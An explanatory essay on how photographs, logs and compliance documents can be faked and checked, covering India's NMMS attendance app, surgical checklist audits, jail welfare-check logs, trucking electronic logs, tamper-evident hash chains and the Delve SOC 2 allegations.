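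The ministry launched a more secure version on 23 October 2026. Daily Excelsior's *Chouhan launches upgraded NMMS app to curb fake attendance* describes checks on the phone, protection against cloning, and liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is facing a living person or a picture of one. Software searches for repeated photographs, and the government withholds wages until someone has verified the flagged entries. The app works offline, and there are exceptions for elderly and disabled workers and for technical problems. The rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, said technology must not deny genuine workers what they are owed.

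Chouhan also said that the app alone does not determine wages, because engineers measure the completed work. This may matter more than the face checks, because a false attendance entry is less useful if an engineer has to confirm that a trench is the right length before anyone gets paid. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* reports a plan for engineers to map each site before, during and after the work, with AI comparing the images, though this still depends on the engineers visiting the sites.

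Early results are mixed. In one part of Uttar Pradesh, an AI check found repeated photographs in four villages after local officials had approved them. Dainik Jagran's *एआई ने पकड़ी 'VB G-RAM G' में चल रही गड़बड़ी* quotes a senior district official who said the local officials could have rejected the pictures. The senior official has asked for the head of the local office to be removed, and the request is now with the district magistrate. In late November, Dainik Jagran reported that attendance in another district had been marked through a clone app from 22 November, a month after the upgrade. One assistant had marked 222 workers present, although the limit was reportedly 40 a day. The department said its AI check would catch any such entries and that it had paid nothing in the earlier cases it found.

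### Faking the repair

This kind of attendance fraud mostly reuses real pictures, but someone with an AI image editor can make a new picture of work that never happened.

In April 2026 the city of Gurugram, near Delhi, assigned a sanitary inspector to clear a mound of garbage from temple land. According to the city's orders, which Business Today describes, the inspector used AI tools to edit photographs of the site and uploaded an "after" picture of clean, evenly paved ground while the garbage complaint was still unresolved. An internal inquiry established this, and the inspector admitted it at a hearing on 1 July. Business Today doesn't report what first made the city suspicious.

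A second Gurugram inspector used an app called Fly GPS to make a phone report a false location, and so appeared on the attendance system while at home. On 9 April, a field inspection found the inspector missing from a post where the system showed them present. When someone called, the inspector admitted being at home. The city ended both inspectors' contracts.

A landlord in Leeds, England, used an AI-generated image to claim that illegally sublet homes had smoke detectors. Council inspectors discovered the deception, and a court convicted and fined the landlord, according to the OECD's *Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants*. This AI-written entry in an incident database doesn't include how the inspectors discovered it, whether by finding the detectors missing when they visited or by noticing something odd about the picture.

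We can't tell from three cases how common such fakes are, and the cases include only people who got caught. But nothing in the reports suggests that software recognised either AI image. In the location case, detecting the fake required a person at the site.

### Searching for reused pictures

The cheapest way to catch reused photographs is to search for duplicates. The computer reduces each picture to a short code called a hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark, so a resized or slightly brightened copy gets almost the same code, and the computer can find it by looking for similar codes.

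Searching a large collection for duplicate photographs produces false alarms. A million photographs form about 500 billion pairs, so even if only one pair in a billion matches by accident, the search flags 500 innocent pairs. Photographs of the same crew in the same field on two mornings may also look like duplicates. An official therefore has to review the matches, which may delay wages. Comparing photographs only within a district reduces accidental matches but misses any photograph reused in another district.

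A duplicate search can find a reused photograph only if the original, or another copy, is in the collection. It would catch a landlord who sent the same photograph of a smoke detector for forty flats, but not one who generated a new image for each flat or used an old picture that nobody had submitted before.

### Controlling the camera and the location

An app can accept only pictures that it takes itself, which stops users from attaching an old or edited file from the phone's gallery. Users can still photograph a print or another screen, or use a clone that imitates the real app and sends a stored picture. The server therefore has to check that the genuine app is running on an unmodified phone, which is the purpose of the device checks in India's October upgrade.

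Liveness detection makes a flat picture of a face less useful for fooling a face check. *MHA’s Deepfake Alert Signals New Front In India’s Battle Against Cyber Fraud* (Debroy, 2026) reports that India's cybercrime agency has warned banks and other digital services that AI-made replicas of people can get past liveness checks. A liveness check also doesn't show that a worker stayed for the day.

Location data stops a careless cheat from taking the photograph at home. But the app normally gets its coordinates from the phone's operating system, and a spoofing program can supply false ones, as happened in Gurugram. The server can check the coordinates against other signs, such as nearby mobile masts or a phone that seems to travel 50 kilometres in a minute. A phone's position is often several metres out, so a limit as strict as 10 metres will give some honest mates an error even when they are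 standing in the right field.

### What a signature can prove

A provenance signature protects the file from the moment the camera makes it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. In a camera that supports it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The camera takes the picture and computes a cryptographic hash of it.
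2. It puts the hash into a small record called a manifest, along with statements such as the time and the device that took the picture.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies who vouches for the key.
4. The recipient's software computes the hash again, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

If someone changes a pixel after step 3, the hashes no longer match. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed manifest that describes the change and points back to the original. Someone can also remove the manifest entirely, so a regulator who wants to prevent this has to reject unsigned pictures, which would shut out honest people with older phones.

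A rule like this would have made the Gurugram edit harder, because the portal could have required an unedited picture signed by a camera, and an "after" image from an AI editor would have failed that check. The protection depends on the signing key staying secret and on the camera signing only what its own sensor captures.

But even with such a camera, the Leeds landlord could have displayed the AI-generated image of a detector on a good monitor and photographed the screen. The camera would have signed the resulting pixels. The council would then have correctly found that the hash matched, the key belonged to a real camera, and nobody had edited the picture since the camera signed it. The signature covers the pixels and the statements in the manifest, and neither records that the detector was on a screen.

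A checker may notice glare or the ripple patterns that screens often produce in photographs, and a camera that measures depth can reveal that it was pointed at a flat image. These checks don't help if the landlord holds a borrowed detector against the ceiling for a picture and then takes it to the next flat, because the 3D scene and the detector are both real. The signature shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but the city still doesn't know whether the landlord fitted a detector.

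### Asking for something unexpected

A regulator can make staging harder by requiring the picture to include something the other party could not have prepared. For example, the city sends the landlord a random four-digit number and gives them five minutes to photograph it beside the alarm in flat 17. A picture from last year has only a one in 10,000 chance of showing the right number.

The handwritten code used to show fairly well that the photograph was new. Now an AI editor can add the code to an old picture in seconds. The city can rule out direct editing by requiring a signed photograph, but the landlord can still edit an old picture, display it on a screen and photograph the screen. A short deadline makes this harder, but it also penalises an honest caretaker with a slow connection.

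The city could ask for evidence that is easy to produce only if the alarm is installed, such as a continuous video that starts at the door of the flat, shows the number, and ends with someone pressing the alarm's test button. It could also choose the flat at random and give no notice. A landlord with one spare detector may be able to fake a single video, but faking videos from five flats at the same time would take five detectors and five people to hold them up, so it would be easier to install the alarms.

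## Logs: checks written down but not done, and what electronic records change

A log entry is usually easier to fake than a photograph, because the writer needs only a pen or keyboard. Some of the best evidence of how far logs can differ from practice comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared thousands of ticks on surgical checklists with what people in the operating theatre said.

### Surgical checklists on video

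The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team is supposed to go through a list aloud at three points: a sign-in before the anaesthetic, a time-out before the first incision, and a sign-out before the patient leaves the room.

An audit of patient notes at one Australian hospital put compliance with the surgical safety checklist at 100%, but observers who watched operations there put it at 3.5% (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021, *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*). The hospital then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign, coached staff, and kept adjusting the process in response to their feedback. Over five rounds of observation, compliance rose to 63%. Auditing the notes could not have shown this improvement, since that measure had started at 100%. The hospital changed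 several things together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

A figure as low as 3.5% depends heavily on what counts as compliance, as a Danish study shows. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital, using video and sound recorded by a system called the OR Black Box. One nurse ticked off the 28 items of the local checklist on a computer, but the reviewers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right stage.

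Measured compliance in the 45 filmed operations depended on the standard used. It was 100% if a time-out only had to take place, and zero if the team had to cover every item, because the best operation reached 72%. The video showed teams completing an average of 47% of the items, compared with 89% in the medical records.

The gap also varied greatly between items:

| Item | Operations where the video showed it | Operations where the record showed it |
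|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity confirmed at sign-in | 45 | 39 |
| Operation site confirmed at sign-in | 21 | 45 |
| Need for antibiotics discussed | 5 | 31 |
| Team members introduced | 3 | 43 |
| Sterile field confirmed at time-out | 0 | 40 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted at sign-out | 15 | 42 |

Some of these gaps exaggerate what the teams left undone. Staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. They also checked the anaesthesia machine and the blood-oxygen monitor silently, and the reviewers marked those items as not done. Silent checks can't explain the gap for introductions, which have to be spoken. The records understated what the team had done to confirm identity.

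The nurse ticked the box for confirming the operation site at sign-in in all 45 records, although the video showed the team doing it in only 21 operations. Because the nurse ticked the box whether or not the team confirmed the site, the tick's likelihood ratio in this sample is exactly 1, and someone reading one patient's record would learn nothing from it. The tick for introductions was almost as uninformative. The published totals imply that the nurse ticked that box in all 3 operations where people introduced themselves and in 40 of the 42 where they didn't, a ratio of 1.05.

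In *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (2026), Rennie, Soenens and colleagues found a similar gap in Belgium. They studied 212 operations on blood vessels in a hybrid operating room, which combines a surgical theatre with imaging equipment. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but video showed that they completed 46.8%. In 12.3% of the procedures, nobody started a time-out. If the 95.5% is an average over all 212 procedures, an average of at least 63% of the items must have been reported as completed in the time-outs that never began.

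Two thirds of these time-outs used an electronic checklist and the rest used paper. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) note that teams using the electronic version completed fewer items, although reviewers saw no significant difference in how well the teams communicated. Moving a checklist from paper to a screen evidently doesn't ensure that people carry out the checks.

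Surgical Safety Technologies, the company behind the OR Black Box, has a commercial interest in such findings, and the Danish team scored its videos at the company's offices. But studies using other methods also found gaps. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* reports that observers at 11 hospitals saw teams complete 27% of the checklist, while the records showed 86%. A US hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance made audio recordings and found that the checklist was executed precisely 73.6% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*. The size of the gap differs between hospitals and scoring rules, so none of these figures is a general error rate for checklists.

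### How false entries happen without a plan to deceive

The median time-out in Copenhagen lasted 0.7 minutes, or about five seconds for each of its eight items. The sign-in had 15 items and lasted a median of 1.8 minutes, during which people prepared equipment, came and went, and talked to the patient, who was still awake. One nurse had to follow all this and record it.

Under that pressure, a tick can easily change its meaning. Suppose a nurse heard the surgeon discuss the operation site with the patient an hour ago. When the box comes up on the screen, the nurse ticks it, believing that everyone knows the site. An auditor later takes the tick to mean that the team stopped and confirmed the site together, which is false, although the nurse didn't intend to mislead anyone.

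Staff can also tick checks at the wrong time. A reader at another hospital, responding online to *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, wrote that staff there often ticked the three stages at random times, sometimes before those stages had happened. That hospital's form was four pages long, with a couple of hundred entries. The reader counted 26 questions on the redesigned Australian form and thought that was still too many.

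Staff also have an incentive to tick boxes for checks they haven't done, because a blank box may prompt a reminder or a question from an auditor, while a false tick normally has no consequences. Turley and Brindle point out that in ordinary hospital audits, the person who reports compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good results. Rank probably matters too. In the Belgian study, more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it thoroughly. When this happens, a nurse has to interrupt a senior surgeon, leave the form incomplete, or tick the boxes anyway.

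Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They found that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and that staff often recorded it as complete when it wasn't. If so, many people in the operating theatre already know that the ticks are unreliable, and the records mislead only those who read them elsewhere.

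Intent doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to punish someone, and it affects which remedies work. The threat of a fine deters a landlord who weighs the cost of testing alarms against the cost of getting caught, but it is much less likely to change the behavior of a nurse who ticks boxes out of habit and doesn't think of this as lying. A shorter form, or a clear rule about who speaks and who ticks, may work better for the nurse.

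### Rounds in jails and prisons

Jail officers make regular rounds of the cells to check that everyone is alive and safe, and they log each round. Officers at the Metropolitan Detention Center, the Los Angeles Police Department's busiest jail, were supposed to check every prisoner and cell every half hour, according to the Associated Press (2016).

The department's inspector general compared the jail's paper logs with 264 hours of security video. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Los Angeles Police Department Metropolitan Detention Center* grew out of a wider review of the city's jails that began in October 2015. Of the 198 checks on the video, 163 (82%) fell short of state regulations or police policy. WitnessLA's *IG Review Reveals LAPD Officers’ Cell Block Checks Violate Policy* gives the breakdown:

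| What the officers did | Checks |
|---|---|
| Did not enter the cell block | 137 |
| Entered, but did not inspect the whole floor | 26 |
| Met the standard | 35 |

That doesn't mean 82% of the log entries were false. An officer who looked through the door of the block at 2:00 and wrote "2:00, checked" recorded something that happened, but it wasn't the check the rule requires. At another of the city's jails, the record itself was false. A man died there from suffocation and epilepsy, and the welfare check times in the log did not match the video of his death. The police opened an internal investigation.

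Matt Johnson, president of the civilian commission that oversees the LAPD, called the findings at the Metropolitan Detention Center troubling but said they did not appear to have led to any injuries or deaths. He said the department had immediately worked with the inspector general to fix the problems. Police officials later told the commission that jailers were checking prisoners every half hour and entering every cell with a blind spot, according to LAist's *Following jail suicide, LAPD says it's taking better care of inmates*.

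A later audit suggests a large improvement. LAPD's *Custody Services Division Audit* reports that 59 of 60 safety checks in one set and all 54 in another were done properly. But this time the department was auditing itself. Even if the auditors picked the 54 checks at random and judged each correctly, a sample of that size could not easily rule out a failure rate of up to about 5%.

The Los Angeles County sheriff runs a separate jail system. In December and January, the county's inspector general visited two of its jails with each jail's managers and watched deputies make their rounds. At one, Twin Towers, deputies used flashlights and spent several seconds looking into each cell, according to a 2026 article on the corrections news site Corrections1. But the inspector general had raised concerns about the quality or timing of checks in about 40% of the 253 deaths in custody from 2020 to 2025.

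These findings can both be true. Deputies who know that their managers and an inspector are watching have a strong reason to do the round properly, so the visit mainly shows that they know how. The 40% comes from rounds that nobody expected to matter, but it isn't the failure rate of ordinary rounds, because investigators look hardest at the checks before a death, and poor checks may make a death more likely. To estimate how deputies behave on a normal night, an inspector would need video of rounds picked at random.

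Federal prisons have had problems with the paper logs themselves, as well as with what officers write in them. DOJ OIG (2024), the inspector general's office at the US Department of Justice, investigated two officers after an assault in which a prisoner died. It concluded that they had skipped several mandatory rounds in a special housing unit, which holds prisoners apart from the others, and had falsified the log. Following their usual practice, staff had photocopied that day's log, put the copy in a binder, and destroyed the original about 30 days later.

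Losing the original made it harder to prosecute the officers. A photocopy may not preserve differences in ink or pressure marks on the page, and either could show that someone filled in a whole night's rounds at once. The prison service's retention schedule required it to keep these logs for six months, but DOJ OIG doubted that even this was long enough for criminal cases. The service also had no standard form for the rounds and no minimum list of what officers must write down. It agreed to all four of the inspector general's recommendations.

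### Comparing the log with something its author can't edit

In Copenhagen, Belgium and Los Angeles, the gap was exposed when logs were compared with a second record that the person filling in the log could not write or change. In England and Wales, the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, who investigates deaths in custody, likewise compares written records of checks with CCTV.

Comparing a log with video is slow. In Los Angeles the inspector general had 264 hours of video for 198 checks, or 80 minutes for each. A reviewer could watch only the five minutes on either side of each logged time, which would cut the total to 33 hours. If someone had written "2:00" but made no round between 1:55 and 2:05, the reviewer would still notice.

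Comparing a log with a second record can also make honest people look dishonest. If the clock on the wall runs seven minutes behind the clock in the camera, every truthful entry will look false. A microphone won't record a nurse's nod in answer to a question. Before calling an entry false, the reviewer has to check that both records use the same clock and that the second one could have captured the act.

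The second record must also be kept as long as the first. A jail that keeps its logs for six months but records over its video after two weeks can compare the two only for the last two weeks. The officers in Los Angeles could not edit the video, but the cameras belonged to the police department. Such footage is good evidence about an individual officer, but weaker evidence if the department itself wants to hide something.

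### Patterns that suggest invented entries

Most logs can't be checked against video, so auditors look for patterns that real work rarely produces. The numbers below are invented, except those from one case in Copenhagen.

Evenly spaced times in a log can show that nobody copied them from a watch, but not whether the rounds were done. Suppose an officer logs 16 rounds in an eight-hour shift, each exactly on the hour or half hour. If each round really began at a random minute, from five minutes early to five minutes late, the chance of all 16 starting exactly on schedule would be one in 11 to the 16th power, which is effectively zero. But the officer may have done every round and simply written "2:00" for the two o'clock round whenever it started.

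Repeated values in a log can be suspicious, and so can a lack of them. Suppose a restaurant records its fridge temperature to a tenth of a degree 300 times. If the readings vary widely enough, each final digit should appear about 30 times, and about 30 readings should end in the same digit as the one before. Someone making up numbers tends to avoid such repeats because they don't look random. Finding only eight would put the log more than four standard deviations below the expected number. But an honest log can also have uneven final digits, because a thermometer that shows only half degrees will produce nothing but zeros and fives, and a good fridge may stay at 3.8 all week.

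Entries can also match each other too neatly. In the Copenhagen records, nurses had ticked five of the sign-in items in the same 31 operations and left all five blank in the other 14. On the video, the number of operations in which each of those checks was seen ranged from 1 to 30. It looks as if the nurses ticked the five boxes as a block. However, the blank boxes mostly concerned the anaesthesia team, so some nurses may have skipped that part because they thought it was someone else's job.

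Bunching at a limit is another warning sign. If the fridge must stay at or below 8°C, and the log has 40 readings of 7.9 or 8.0 but only two of 8.1 or 8.2, somebody may be rounding failures down. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported readings bunched this way. But a cook who turns the fridge down whenever it gets close to 8°C would create a similar pattern while obeying the rule.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 1% of honest logs, and an auditor runs ten independent tests, about 9.6% of honest logs will fail at least one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 logs are invented and the tests catch all 20. The tests will also flag about 94 of the 980 honest logs, so more than four in five flagged logs will be honest.

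These patterns are useful for deciding which logs to check against other evidence, but are weak grounds for punishing anyone. They work best on people who don't know about them. A spreadsheet can add a few random minutes to every invented round, and AI tools can write a plausible log with uneven times, repeated digits and the occasional minor fault.

### When a machine writes the log

Automatic recording removes some chances to invent entries, and the United States has tested it nationwide in trucking. To prevent crashes caused by tired drivers, federal rules generally let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. With a paper log, a driver who had driven for 12 hours could write down 11.

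From December 2017, most drivers who had kept paper logs had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time whenever the truck moves. Inspectors began enforcing the rule strictly in April 2018. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) reports that roadside inspectors found fewer violations of the driving-hours limits once the rule was in force.

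That drop probably reflects a real change in behaviour. Overruns are easier to spot in an electronic log than in a paper one, so inspectors should have found more violations if drivers had carried on as before. Some drivers may have learned to cheat in other ways, though. The device detects when the truck is moving, but the driver still enters other work by hand and can record two hours of loading as rest.

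The researchers compared small trucking companies, which mostly had to switch to electronic logs, with large ones, most of which already used them. Crashes at the small companies did not fall relative to the large ones, and the small companies' drivers got more citations for unsafe driving such as speeding.

Drivers with electronic logs might speed up to finish a trip within the 11-hour driving limit. A 680-mile trip takes 11 hours and 20 minutes at an average of 60 miles an hour, but 10 hours and 48 minutes at 63. A driver with a paper log could average 60 and leave out the last 20 minutes, while a driver with an electronic log has to go faster or stop for the night just short of the destination.

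The speeding figures are open to dispute because citations depend on the police as well as the driver. Officers may have patrolled more, or written more speeding tickets once they found fewer problems in the logs. The comparison with large companies partly addresses this objection, since a general crackdown on trucks should have affected both groups, but it doesn't rule out a crackdown aimed at small companies. Speed data from the trucks would be better evidence.

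Even if drivers did speed up, that may not fully explain why crashes stayed level. The overruns that the devices prevented may have been short ones that had caused few crashes anyway. Either explanation describes a form of decoupling, in which the log became more accurate and drivers broke the hours limit less often, but without the safety gain that the limit was meant to bring.

A jail could automate its log in a similar way by fixing an electronic tag to the far wall of each cell block and giving officers a reader that records the time when it touches the tag. An officer could then no longer log a round without entering the block, which was the problem with 137 of the 163 deficient checks in Los Angeles. But an officer could walk straight to the tag and back without looking into a single cell. Two officers could also share the work by giving one of them both readers.

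### Building a log that reveals later changes

Someone may still want to change an entry after it is made, and a tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable. Suppose a restaurant must log its fridge temperature three times a day, and any reading above 8°C is a failure. On Monday the cook enters 4, 9 and 5 degrees, and the manager wants to change the 9 to a 4.

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, the same kind of code that can identify exact copies of a photograph. It works on text of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Hashing each entry separately would not stop the manager, who could change the 9 and then replace the entry's code to match.

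The next step is to chain the hashes, so that each code depends on the new entry and the code before it. For example, a toy formula could multiply the previous code by 3, add 7 times the new temperature, and keep the last two digits. If the starting number is 50 and the first temperature is 4, the formula gives 3 × 50 + 7 × 4 = 178, so the first entry's code is 78.

| Entry | Original temperature | Original code | Altered temperature | New code |
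|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 78 | 4 | 78 |
| 2 | 9 | 97 | 4 | 62 |
| 3 | 5 | 26 | 5 | 21 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third code, even though the third temperature is the same. The last code therefore depends on the entire log. With only 100 possible codes, the manager could easily find other temperatures that also produce a last code of 26. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes, which makes this search hopeless.

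But the manager can still recalculate the whole chain and present a consistent log that ends in 21. To prevent this, the restaurant has to give the latest code to someone outside. Each night it sends the final code to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The service never sees the temperatures. If an inspector later recalculates the chain and gets 21, but the service signed 26 on Monday night, somebody changed the log after the service signed the code.

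The manager can still alter entries until the code goes out on Monday night. Sending it every hour would shorten that period. Frequent timestamps also make it harder to fill in a log late, because someone who invents Monday's entries on Friday can't get a timestamp from Monday.

A manager who plans ahead could keep two logs, one accurate and one falsified, get timestamps for both, and show the inspector whichever is more convenient. The city can prevent this by requiring each restaurant to publish a single code per day in one designated place, so that everyone checks the log against the same code.

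### Checking one entry in a million

With a simple chain, an inspector who wants to verify one entry against the latest code needs every entry after it. This is easy with three temperatures but hard with a million. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs instead of one after another.

For Monday's log, the software first hashes each entry separately to get A, B and C. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and hashes AB with C to get a single code called the root. The restaurant sends the root to the timestamping service.

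To prove that the 9-degree reading was in the log, the restaurant shows the inspector that entry along with A and C. The inspector hashes the entry to get B, combines it with A to get AB, and combines AB with C. If the result equals the timestamped root, the reading was there on Monday. The inspector doesn't need to see the other two temperatures. (There are few possible temperatures, so a curious inspector could hash them all and see which one gives A. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.)

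Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so a proof for one entry among a million needs only about 20 hashes. Similar proofs can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones added at the end. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to help detect fraudulent website certificates.

### False from the start, or never entered

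Protecting an entry from later changes doesn't make it true. A cook who never opens the fridge can type in temperatures of 4, 4 and 5, and the system will preserve those numbers. If the two federal officers had typed their invented rounds into a tamper-evident log, the log would have been strong evidence of what they wrote and when, but investigators would still have needed another source, such as video, to learn that nobody had walked the unit.

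A timestamp doesn't preserve the log either. Nobody can turn a hash back into the entries, so a prison that deletes its log after 30 days is left with a hash and nothing to compare it with.

The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody entered. Numbering the entries exposes a deletion, because entry 57 can't follow entry 55. But if the fridge broke down overnight and the cook wrote nothing, the numbers would have no gap. A fixed schedule, such as a reading every four hours, would expose the omission, just as it exposes a landlord's missing sheet for March.

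The restaurant could connect a thermometer directly to the log, so that readings arrive on schedule without the cook. That would rule out typed-in temperatures and forgotten readings, much as the engine connection did for driving hours. The city would then have to make sure the thermometer stayed in the right fridge, because a manager with a failing fridge could move the probe to a working one.

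## Policies, minutes and certificates: when documents stand in for practice

Outsiders usually have to judge from documents whether a company follows its anti-bribery policy, because no sensor can record this the way a thermometer can automatically log a fridge's temperature. The documents might be the policy, the minutes of the meeting where the board approved it, and perhaps a certificate from an auditor. The company can write the policy and minutes in an afternoon without changing anything its employees do.

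### Two kinds of decoupling

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why formal rules and daily work often differ, which they called decoupling. Organisations adopt many of their rules and departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Having them makes it easier to attract money, staff and customers, whether or not they help with the work. Sometimes they get in its way, and an organisation can deal with this by keeping the rules on paper and letting people work as before.

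This arrangement lasts only while nobody looks closely. Meyer and Rowan noticed that such organisations avoid inspection or turn it into a ceremony, and that people inside and outside tend to assume everyone is acting in good faith. Decoupling can therefore continue for years without anyone planning a deception.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but doing so does little to achieve the policy's goal.

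Suppose an engineering company's anti-bribery policy requires staff to vet every foreign sales agent before paying a commission. Paying agents without vetting them would be policy–practice decoupling. Now suppose the sales team does check each agent against a list of people convicted of bribery and files the result, but the agents who pay bribes have never been caught. They all pass, and the bribes continue. This is means–ends decoupling, and an auditor who only checks that each agent has a file would give the company a perfect score. The electronic logs in American trucks may be a real example of means–ends decoupling.

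Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common because outside pressure for audits and evaluation makes it harder to ignore a policy completely. If so, stricter auditing may just lead organizations that ignored a policy to carry it out without achieving its purpose. The engineering company, for example, would hire someone to check names against the list, but its agents would still pay bribes.

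### Which promises companies keep

Some written commitments predict what a company will do. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined whether compliance improved after some of these facilities promised to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

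Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it, as were those that had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

Surveillance helps and threats don't, according to Short and Toffel, because self-policing depends partly on a company's own willingness to obey the law. Regular inspections can support that willingness, but a company that signs up under threat may only want the threat to go away. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. It is also least reliable at facilities with bad records, where a regulator would gain most from an improvement.

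In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same two researchers asked whether facilities that report their own violations police themselves well. They found that facilities that reported violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had treated the reports as a good sign and shifted inspections towards other facilities, which the results suggest was reasonable.

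Fewer inspections could make a facility's compliance record look better, because inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. The drop in inspections doesn't so easily explain the better environmental performance. It's also possible that a new manager reported the old violations and cleaned up the plant, in which case the reporting didn't cause the improvement. The cause hardly matters to a regulator who only wants to know which facilities to trust. But a regulator who responds to these reports by ending all inspections would remove the surveillance that made promises more reliable in the earlier study.

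Customers can act as inspectors too. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) covers 199 firms in China certified to an international management standard. Some had built the standard into their daily work, while others had adopted it mostly for show. How fully a firm followed the standard depended on whether its customers cared about it, whether they monitored the firm, and whether the firm expected them to punish it for falling short.

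Every firm in that group had a certificate, so a buyer couldn't use it to tell the serious firms from the others. Knowing whether a firm's customers visited the factory would have been more useful. Similarly, an American facility's promise to self-police was better evidence if the facility had a decent record, had volunteered, and still expected inspectors. Admitting a specific violation was probably the best sign.

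### What a SOC 2 report is

In the United States, companies that buy software commonly ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report to find out whether the supplier will keep their data safe. The report follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier describes its system and lists its controls, which are measures such as encrypting laptops, and an independent accountant tests them. The report gives the accountant's opinion on those particular controls and is not a certification, although people often call it one.

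A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year.

Suppose a supplier has a rule that people who leave the company lose access to its systems within 24 hours. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and would achieve its purpose. For a Type II report, the auditor picks some of the people who left during the period and checks when each lost access. If nobody left, the auditor has nothing to test and must say so in the report.

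The value of the report depends on who wrote which part. The supplier writes the description of its system and signs a statement that it is accurate. The tests, their results and the opinion have to come from the auditor. If the supplier, or a company working for it, also wrote those parts and the auditor merely signed them, the report would be a self-attestation.

### The allegations against Delve

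Delve is a San Francisco start-up, founded in 2023, whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In December 2025 its customers received an anonymous email about a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of audit reports. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), a long investigation published the following March, accuses the company of faking compliance. Its anonymous author claims to work for a former customer and wrote it with help from people at other customers.

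According to the accusation, Delve's form for recording a board meeting came prefilled with minutes covering finances, risk, strategy and hiring. The customer only had to add details such as the date and attendees. deepdelver writes that their own company accepted these minutes for a meeting that never took place.

It also adopted a ready-made policy of managing all its laptops centrally, but employees changed the security settings by hand and uploaded screenshots, which would be a clear case of policy–practice decoupling. The most serious claim is that Delve itself marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of it, and attached the same boilerplate evidence for each.

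The other part concerns who wrote the audits. The leak contained 575 files, of which deepdelver counts 494 as SOC 2 reports, and 493 of these contained the same sentence about software that scans devices. The figure of 493 comes from searching for single sentences, so it doesn't show that the reports were identical throughout. The files were drafts, and some entries were apparently tests of the system, with "sdf" typed in place of a company's name.

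But deepdelver also reports that the auditor's tests and conclusions were identical across the hundreds of drafts. Some drafts already contained the auditor's favourable opinion before the customer had supplied a company description or a signature. All 259 Type II files contained the statement that one control could not be tested because there had been no security incidents.

The anonymous accuser admits to knowingly adopting inaccurate policies and to keeping quiet when those policies led to false answers to a buyer's security questions. These admissions would carry more weight from a named person, who would have more to lose. The files are better evidence than the personal story because other people can open them and repeat the searches.

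### Delve's reply

Delve denied the accusations in a blog post that Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to 20 March. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company doesn't conduct audits or issue reports. Delve says it collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit. It says licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from a network of accredited firms.

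Delve also says the reports repeat text because customers of most compliance software adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, and because the templates come from the auditors. It describes the board minutes as a starting point that customers are responsible for reviewing and changing, and says other companies in the industry offer the same.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, was more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, had stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and was offering every active customer a free new audit. It would also make clearer in the software that the minutes and policies were only starting points.

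None of this is an admission of fraud. Kaushik describes the accusations as a mix of invented claims and data taken out of context, and alleges that an attacker became a customer under false pretences, stole internal data and used it for a smear campaign. In a December email that deepdelver reproduces, Kaushik had blamed human error for exposing the spreadsheet and told customers that their reports were still valid.

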